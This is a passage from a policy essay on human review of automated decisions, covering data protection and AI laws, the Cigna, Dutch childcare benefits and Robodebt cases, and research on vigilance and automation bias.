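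ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

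## How human review entered law, ethics codes and company policy

Outside the armed forces, rules on human review began with worries about government files. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French project to link the records that different public bodies held on each citizen. After an outcry, the government appointed a commission, and in January 1978 parliament passed a data protection law that limited what computers could decide about people.

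### From the French law to the GDPR

The second article of the French law set a stricter rule for judges than for officials and private firms. A judge assessing someone's behaviour could not base a ruling on an automated profile of that person. Officials and firms could use such a profile, but not as the "sole basis" (*seul fondement*) of a decision. A bank, for example, could use one as long as it also considered something else.

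The European Union adopted a version of the weaker rule. Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive allowed exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

In a 1992 memorandum explaining its reasons, the European Commission had warned that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it. This is a fair description of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. But the article covered only decisions made without a human decision-maker, so it did not apply when a person deferred to the computer's result.

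The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely". Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must give the person at least "the right to obtain human intervention", a chance to state their view and a way to contest the decision.

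Under Article 22, a human can therefore be involved at two points. If someone takes part before the decision is made, the decision isn't solely automated and the article doesn't apply. After a solely automated decision, a human looks at the case if the affected person asks.

### The ethics codes

By 2019 human review had spread from data protection law to general statements about AI. In April of that year an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The group described three ways to meet it:

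- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The group thought this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- Human in command: a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when to use it.

These definitions are loose. An insurance executive who chooses the claims software and reads a quarterly report on it could be "in command" without seeing a single refused claim. However, the group's guidelines did call for more extensive testing and stricter governance wherever people could exercise less oversight.

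A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its principles on AI. The 2019 version gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard, to be used as the context required. A 2024 revision changed the example to "human agency and oversight". UNESCO's member states went further in November 2021, when they adopted a recommendation that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". They also widened human oversight to include public oversight, and accepted that people may choose to hand over control in limited contexts.

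Companies were writing similar principles. Google promised in June 2018 that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", a few months after its staff protested against its work on military drone footage. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and others, and found that 69 per cent included human control of technology.

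None of these texts was binding. The word "appropriate" in Google's promise, as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, also let the organisation that made the commitment decide how much control was enough.

### How adding a person can remove protection

The GDPR is binding, but if "solely" in Article 22 is read literally, a token human check can leave a patient with less protection under that article than full automation would. Suppose a patient consents to automated decisions and the insurer's software refuses the knee operation by itself. The patient can then demand that a person reconsider the case. If a clerk instead approves every refusal in two seconds, from a screen that shows only a claim number, then on the literal reading a human took part and Article 22 doesn't apply. The patient loses the right to demand a review, though they may still have a contract to enforce and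 a regulator to complain to.

Quick review also saves the insurer money. A clerk who spends two seconds on each refusal gets through 1,800 an hour, compared with six for a clerk who spends ten minutes on each. If either clerk's review is enough to exempt the refusals from the rule, the rule gives the insurer no reason to pay for the slower one.

New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when employers judge for themselves whether a person's role exempts them. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrowed this to three situations:

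- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The output counts for more than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

If an employer says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, it can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about that conclusion.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used tools the law covers and others may have decided that their recruiters' involvement exempted them. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an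 outsider can't tell these cases apart from a violation.

The city learned little more from its own enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the responsible agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Regulators and courts reply

European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading before the GDPR took effect. Their guidelines, as revised in February 2018, warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The review had to be more than a token gesture, so the clerk's two-second check would not count. The reviewer also had to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities wanted organisations to record how far a person was involved and at what stage.

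British legislators later put a similar idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

Someone still has to find out what the reviewer actually does, and in a dispute between Uber and several of its drivers, that took a lawsuit and an appeal. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud, and it told the courts that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the court of appeal did not in April 2023, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than symbolic.

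In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Baum and Laux note. The case concerned a German loan applicant, known only as OQ, whom a bank had turned down after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions.

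The court worried that an applicant would get no explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe one under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore treated the scoring itself, which involves no person, as the decision, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

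This makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. If one bank refuses almost everyone with a low score and another treats the score as a minor factor, the same score counts as a decision at the first bank and only as information at the second. The court did not say how much reliance is "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the judges did not need to consider a lender that overrides the score one time in five.

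### Colorado's presumption

American states have tried to specify what counts as human involvement when defining the technology they regulate. California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a three-part test for involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A two-second approval would fail this test, but as under Article 22 of the GDPR, enough human involvement still takes a system outside the rules.

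Colorado had earlier tried a middle category for processing that a person merely reviewed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* separated this from "solely automated" processing and from processing in which a person was meaningfully involved. Companies had to assess the risks of certain profiling in all three categories, but could refuse a customer's request to opt out when a person was meaningfully involved.

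On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). It replaced a broader AI act that had never taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly applied the new law to technology used to "materially influence" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

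CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from an association of technology companies, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside Colorado's law on automated decision-making if "a human retains full decision authority", even when someone refers to the output. But authority is only one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The clerk who spends two seconds on each case may have full authority to reject every refusal and never use it. FPF's *Colorado ADM Chatbot Comment Letter* (2026), from a privacy think tank, made a more useful distinction between whether the human review is meaningful and whether the output settles the decision, since a recruiter could think hard about a score and still have no other information on which to base the decision.

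The attorney general, who heads the Department of Law, adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that presume the opposite of what the trade groups wanted. Staney (2026) quotes Rule 6.2 in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Under the rule, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process, unless the employer can show otherwise.

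According to Staney, the evidence an employer can use includes:

- an independent review of "substantial information" other than the output
- "the time reasonably necessary" to carry it out
- the reviewer's authority to conduct the review, and their knowledge of the subject
- a decision that went against the output.

In one example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

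Comparing how the three American laws treat different managers shows how much depends on the definition. The table assumes that the manager understands the score and is free to disregard it:

| What the hiring manager does | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the top name on the list and reads nothing else | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gives the score and the interview equal weight | Not covered | Probably not covered | Presumed covered |
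| Relies on interviews and work samples, but also sees the score | Not covered | Probably not covered | Presumed covered, probably rebuttable |

Business groups objected to the draft presumption. The October version applied if the output concerned the individual, had been reviewed by the decision-maker, and was "consistent with the outcome". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this test confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw said a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accurate tools and discourage human review.

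Crenshaw is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a manager and a program each decide correctly whether to reject an applicant 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 82 per cent of cases even if the manager never sees the program's answer. Over 500 applicants, though, they should disagree about 90 times, whereas a manager who copies the program will never disagree. An employer with good records could use this difference to defend itself, and the adopted rules let it cite decisions that went against the output. The presumption also puts the burden on the employer, which can keep those records, while a rejected applicant cannot find out how long anyone spent on their file.

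The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, and an employer can lose that argument without having discriminated against anyone. The main consequence is that rejected applicants gain several rights. According to Staney, the employer must send a disclosure within 30 days of the decision. If an applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required the disclosure to describe what any human reviewers did. Its examples included an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores.

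The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it straight away. Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The laws described so far mostly use human involvement to determine whether a rule applies. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

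The first paragraph of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

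The fourth paragraph sets out what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene or stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

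Points (a) and (c) match what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and (d) and (e) match causal power. Point (b) partly covers self-control, although knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. No point concerns fitting intentions, so the list doesn't rule out paying reviewers by the number of files they close.

The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five, and they judge independently, both will confirm only one in 25. But if the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate can stay at one in five. If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can lift the requirement for police, migration,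 border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

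This differs from the involvement in Article 22 of the GDPR. Baum and Laux point out that the common reading of the GDPR requires someone in the chain of decision, whereas they understand Article 14 as concerning someone outside the chain who is prepared and able to correct it. The insurer could satisfy one without satisfying the other, if both applied to it. The clerk who spends two seconds on a refusal might take it outside a literal reading of Article 22 but would not meet the standard of Article 14. A well-trained clerk who watches the refusals go out and can withdraw any of them might meet that standard, but each refusal the clerk leaves alone remains solely automated under the GDPR.

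Article 14 might not help the patient with the knee operation. For health insurance, the Act lists assessing risks and setting prices for individuals as high-risk uses. Software that a private insurer uses to refuse claims doesn't obviously fall under either.

Human involvement can also keep a system out of the high-risk category. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. This exemption is narrower than New York's. It never applies to systems that profile people, and a provider that uses it must document its reasoning and register the system.

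### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards meant to supply the details weren't ready. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but no company has to comply with it yet.

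The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### What the rules leave open

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that companies must have a human in the loop but that "nobody says who exactly the person is". This is too harsh on the Act, since Article 26 at least describes the person's competence, training and authority. McClune's criticism about how to comply is more justified, because the Act doesn't define these qualities in terms an inspector could measure.

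None of the laws and codes in this section sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Colorado comes closest with "the time reasonably necessary". European deployers must give their overseers support, which could presumably include time. An insurer that allows each clerk 90 seconds per refusal would have to wait for a regulator or a court to decide whether that is enough.

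The rules also don't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act requires no such figure for the human overseer, or for the system and the overseer together. A deployer could know that its software wrongly rejects 3 per cent of applicants without knowing how many of those mistakes its reviewers catch.

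A regulator could test reviewers with planted errors of the kind Mitchell and colleagues recommend. For example, it could require each reviewer to catch at least 16 out of 20. A reviewer who normally catches 90 per cent of errors would pass about 96 per cent of the time, and one who catches half would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The planted cases would have to resemble real errors, and reviewers might become more careful if they knew a test was under way. Even so, a regulator would learn more from an imperfect test than from a job description and a training certificate.

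The evidence the laws call for is mostly about how the review was carried out. In Colorado, a hiring manager who spends an hour on every file and reads all of it has a good chance of rebutting the presumption, even if they have never caught one of the software's mistakes.

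## What organisations did in practice

Few companies publicly report that a person oversees their AI. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examines what 2,972 companies in 11 industries disclose about AI. Of these, 43.7 per cent publicly communicate an AI strategy and 40 per cent report that the board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12.4 per cent, or about 370 companies, report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

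### Counting policies

The researchers collected annual reports, privacy policies, web pages and other public documents. A large language model then filled in a standard questionnaire for each company. The researchers told it to enter an answer only where a document gave explicit evidence, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. They also invited the companies to correct and add to the results.

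The researchers call their own checking "human-in-the-loop quality assurance". Analysts reviewed the model's output during development, then spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, or about 300 companies. Most of the other companies' records may have entered the dataset without an analyst seeing them. That can be a reasonable way to check a survey, but it uses "human-in-the-loop" loosely.

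The 12.4 per cent figure could be too low, because the rest includes companies that said nothing as well as companies that said they had no such policy. A manufacturer might make its engineers check every output and never mention it in an annual report. But the researchers favoured large companies in their sample, and the largest were nearly twice as likely as the smallest to have an AI strategy, so the share among ordinary businesses may well be lower.

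Even a perfect count of policies would measure only how many organisations endorse human review. Fowler (2026), in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, gives an example from the same research. The German software company SAP says that its internal AI handles repetitive tasks and supports decisions, while employees keep the final judgement. To tell whether SAP has adopted human review, an outsider would need to know how often employees change the AI's proposals and how often they should.

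Some other answers suggest many companies would struggle to produce such evidence. Only 2.7 per cent report having a formal registry of their AI models, and 15.4 per cent say they can trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation. Without a list of its models, a company can hardly show that somebody oversees each one.

Of the 836 companies that report assessing the impact of their AI, 28.7 per cent also report an oversight policy, compared with about 6 per cent of the rest. Companies that look for possible harms may be more likely to put someone in charge of preventing them. But some companies publish more than others, which alone could explain much of the difference.

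### Asking people what they do

In July 2024, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The State of AI* (March 2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27 per cent said that employees reviewed all its output before use. A similar share said that people checked a fifth of the output or less.

This doesn't mean that review is twice as common as policies requiring it. McKinsey's question covered all sorts of generated material, including marketing drafts in which a mistake may do little harm, and the answers depended on respondents knowing what their colleagues did. Neither survey gives the share of errors that reviewers caught. The New York State comptroller's 2025 audit doesn't give it either, because it concerned bias audits and notices to job applicants, not the work of recruiters.

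Interviews show more clearly how differently organisations handle the same technology. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as defence, banking, aviation and government. One worked for a national ministry where 94 per cent of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generated 22 per cent of the production code. An engineer at a software-services firm compared the technology to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant checking.

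Bosch and colleagues propose that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should match the organisation's ability to support it through oversight, testing, limits on what the system can reach, and records of what it did. A team that lets an AI agent release code by itself would need more of these than a team that uses AI only for suggestions. They don't think more human oversight is always better, and they offer their proposal as a hypothesis for others to test. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own networks, and most were architects or technical leaders, who may know the intended checks better than the ones their colleagues actually perform.

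### Cigna's bulk refusals

In a few cases, journalists, courts and public inquiries have come close to showing what a reviewer does over a working day, which surveys can't do, but those cases attracted attention because they went wrong.

Patients suing the American health insurer Cigna say its policies promised that a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. ProPublica reported in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum that many states also require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

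For some common tests and treatments, Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the conditions for which it would pay for each procedure. If the diagnosis on a claim wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Two others complained that the claims reached them without basic information about the patient.

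Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, which is about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, about 3,000 every working day.

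The documents also show how Cigna added one procedure to the list, a test of the autonomic nervous system. Until 2014 it paid every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test even though the staff also warned of "a negative customer experience".

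Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was among the patients whose claims Cigna refused. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his records and overturned the decision, seven months after the test.

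Cigna disputes this account of PxDx. Cigna (2023) called it a simple process that speeds up payment for relatively low-cost procedures, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) repeated in its answer to the patients' lawsuit that PxDx is not an algorithm. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. The Cigna Group says most patients pay nothing extra after a PxDx refusal, because doctors in its network should not bill them. It said these refusals make up about 1 per cent of its total claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*.

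These points are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, but not to whether a doctor reviewed the claims. Software that compares two codes and follows a rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But a company that doesn't regard such software as AI may leave it out when reporting on its AI policies, and a survey of those policies would then miss it.

In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the patients' case to continue. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected a reading of the policy under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also considered a California law that lets only a competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, and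 thought a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage of a case the court has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had behaved in this way. The judge dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx, after Cigna submitted evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and had sent no such letter to those three.

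Two named patients remain in the case after another left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides reported later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask for permission to represent everyone in the same position. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

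### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who was supposed to examine each one by hand. The model did not refuse applications by itself.

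Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of a parent's risk score. The model took into account whether the parent was Dutch, for example, but an official looking at a high score couldn't tell whether nationality had contributed to it.

Officials also had little room for judgement once they found a mistake, because the tax authority treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid the last €200 of their own share of the fees, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this strict reading of the law until October 2019.

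Tens of thousands of parents received demands they should not have had to pay, often for tens of thousands of euros, and many fell deep into debt. The model was only one of the ways the authority selected parents, so a better explanation of the risk score would not have helped all of them. In the case that exposed the affair, for example, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because human investigators suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud.

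In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. She had the information and had reached the right conclusion, but her superiors didn't follow her advice, and she could not make anyone act on it.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the handling of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. A year later the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality.

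The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. In 2025 it was still processing their claims for further losses. By then Palmen had become the junior minister responsible for compensation.

### Robodebt

Unlike in the other two cases, the Australian government had not promised that an official would review each decision in its Robodebt scheme. It promised that the scheme would save money, and in 2015 it estimated the savings at A$1.7 billion. People on welfare were to have a chance to correct the figures online before the government raised a debt.

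The welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income that people reported with tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. This took time, so the agency pursued only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches it found each year. From 2016 a computer sent people letters about mismatches instead, at one point about 20,000 a week. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply payslips, the computer raised a debt based on an average of their yearly income, and no official checked the result.

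Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. They correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which the computer spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. It then counts A$13,000 as unreported income during the benefit period and calculates a debt.

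A careful officer would have seen the problem as soon as the payslips arrived. Without the officer, only the person accused of owing the debt could stop it. If that person did not respond, the debt went ahead, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Some people never received the letter because the agency had sent it to an old address.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, claimed from Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it agreed to repay what it had collected. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging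 had no proper legal basis.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but opened an investigation in February 2025.

### What the reviewers lacked

The failures in these cases fall into four groups, and most of the cases belong to more than one:

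| Failure | Where it occurred | What went unchecked or uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | Robodebt | Nobody compared the average with real payslips |
| No information | Cigna's PxDx, Dutch benefits | Doctors didn't open the file; officials couldn't see the reason for a score |
| No time | Cigna's PxDx | Doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim |
| No authority | Dutch benefits | Officials couldn't reduce a demand to fit the mistake |

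The groups roughly match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, except the one about the reviewer's own intentions, which are less clear in these cases. Robodebt is the only case in which the organisation was not lagging in the sense used here, because it had not promised a review by staff.

Meeting one condition for effective human review may achieve little if another is still missing. If Cigna had given its doctors ten minutes for each PxDx claim but kept the files closed, they would still have had only the same two codes to review. A Dutch official who knew why the model had picked a parent would still have had to demand the full €10,000.

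Reviewers can lack time even when they have everything else they need. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who opened the files and found mistakes such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost certain refusal. According to Day, her bosses put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Nurses had made the errors she caught, so an organisation can turn review into a formality even without automation.

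Someone counting published policies would have recorded the Dutch tax authority's manual checks as human oversight. They would probably have recorded Cigna's signatures the same way if Cigna had classified PxDx as AI.

The reviewers who caught errors mostly worked outside the organisation and saw a case only after someone had appealed. The doctor who overturned van Terheyden's refusal had the medical record, enough time to read it and the power to change the result. Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears welfare appeals, also had the evidence, time and power he needed when he ruled in March 2017 that the government could not prove a debt by averaging.

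Such reviewers can only help people who object. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. If patients with good claims appeal at the same rate as everyone else, about 95 per cent of wrong refusals stand even if every justified appeal succeeds. Carney's ruling also applied only to the debt he was reviewing. The government did not challenge it in a higher court, where a loss would have threatened the whole scheme, and went on raising debts by averaging for more than two years.

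## Why reviewers who are present miss errors

Experiments going back to the 1940s suggest that reviewers would still miss many errors even if an insurer gave them everything that Cigna's doctors lacked. This is partly because the software is usually right.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, according to the US National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

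Mackworth's subjects watched a clock hand that moved one step at a time, and had to respond whenever it jumped two. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one movement a second, that is one movement in 150. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. A break after the first half hour restored performance completely.

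Later research suggests that the watchers were often still paying attention when they missed signals. During a watch, false alarms become less frequent along with correct detections. Signal detection theory explains this by separating people's ability to tell a signal from everything else from the amount of evidence they want before they report one. In many experiments, the ability stays steady but people start to want more evidence, perhaps because they have learned how rare the signals are. Someone who reports a doubtful jump in the fifth minute may dismiss the same jump in the sixtieth. An insurance clerk could likewise notice something odd about a refusal and still let it through.

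People also miss more signals when events come faster, even if the same proportion of events are signals. An insurer that speeds up the clerk's queue may therefore lower the share of errors the clerk catches, as well as the time spent on each file.

Reading a claim is more absorbing than watching a clock, so Mackworth's figures may not apply to it. In some experiments with complicated displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

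### When the automation is steady

A reviewer usually has other work and must decide how much attention the software deserves. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in 1993 with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults and fixed them. If the system missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and fix it.

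Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants with the steady automation noticed about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose automation alternated.

The researchers called this complacency. It didn't require excellent automation, since the steady group included people whose system missed 7 of 16 faults. But it seemed to depend on competing work, because when participants in a second experiment only had to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures.

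The psychologist Neville Moray later objected to the word "complacency". If a gauge is rarely wrong, a sensible person with three tasks will look at it rarely and will sometimes miss a fault. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. This is a fair defence of the operator, though the missed fault can still harm someone. The argument also implies that telling reviewers to be more careful won't achieve much unless someone takes other work away from them.

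### Losing track of the situation

A reviewer who does look may no longer understand what they see. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness, divides it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with five levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. The system then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

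After the automation failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They had seen much the same facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had gone from working out an answer to passively receiving one. Understanding declined less among people who kept more of the decision for themselves.

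Bainbridge had predicted this kind of difficulty for plant operators who have to take over suddenly. It also affects review, because judging a proposal takes some of the same understanding as producing one. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with software developers who use AI agents and had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", struggling to fix even simple faults.

### Preferring the computer's answer

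Automation bias can mislead people who have the correct answer in front of them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. All of them had gauges that they knew were always right. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges, announced events and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

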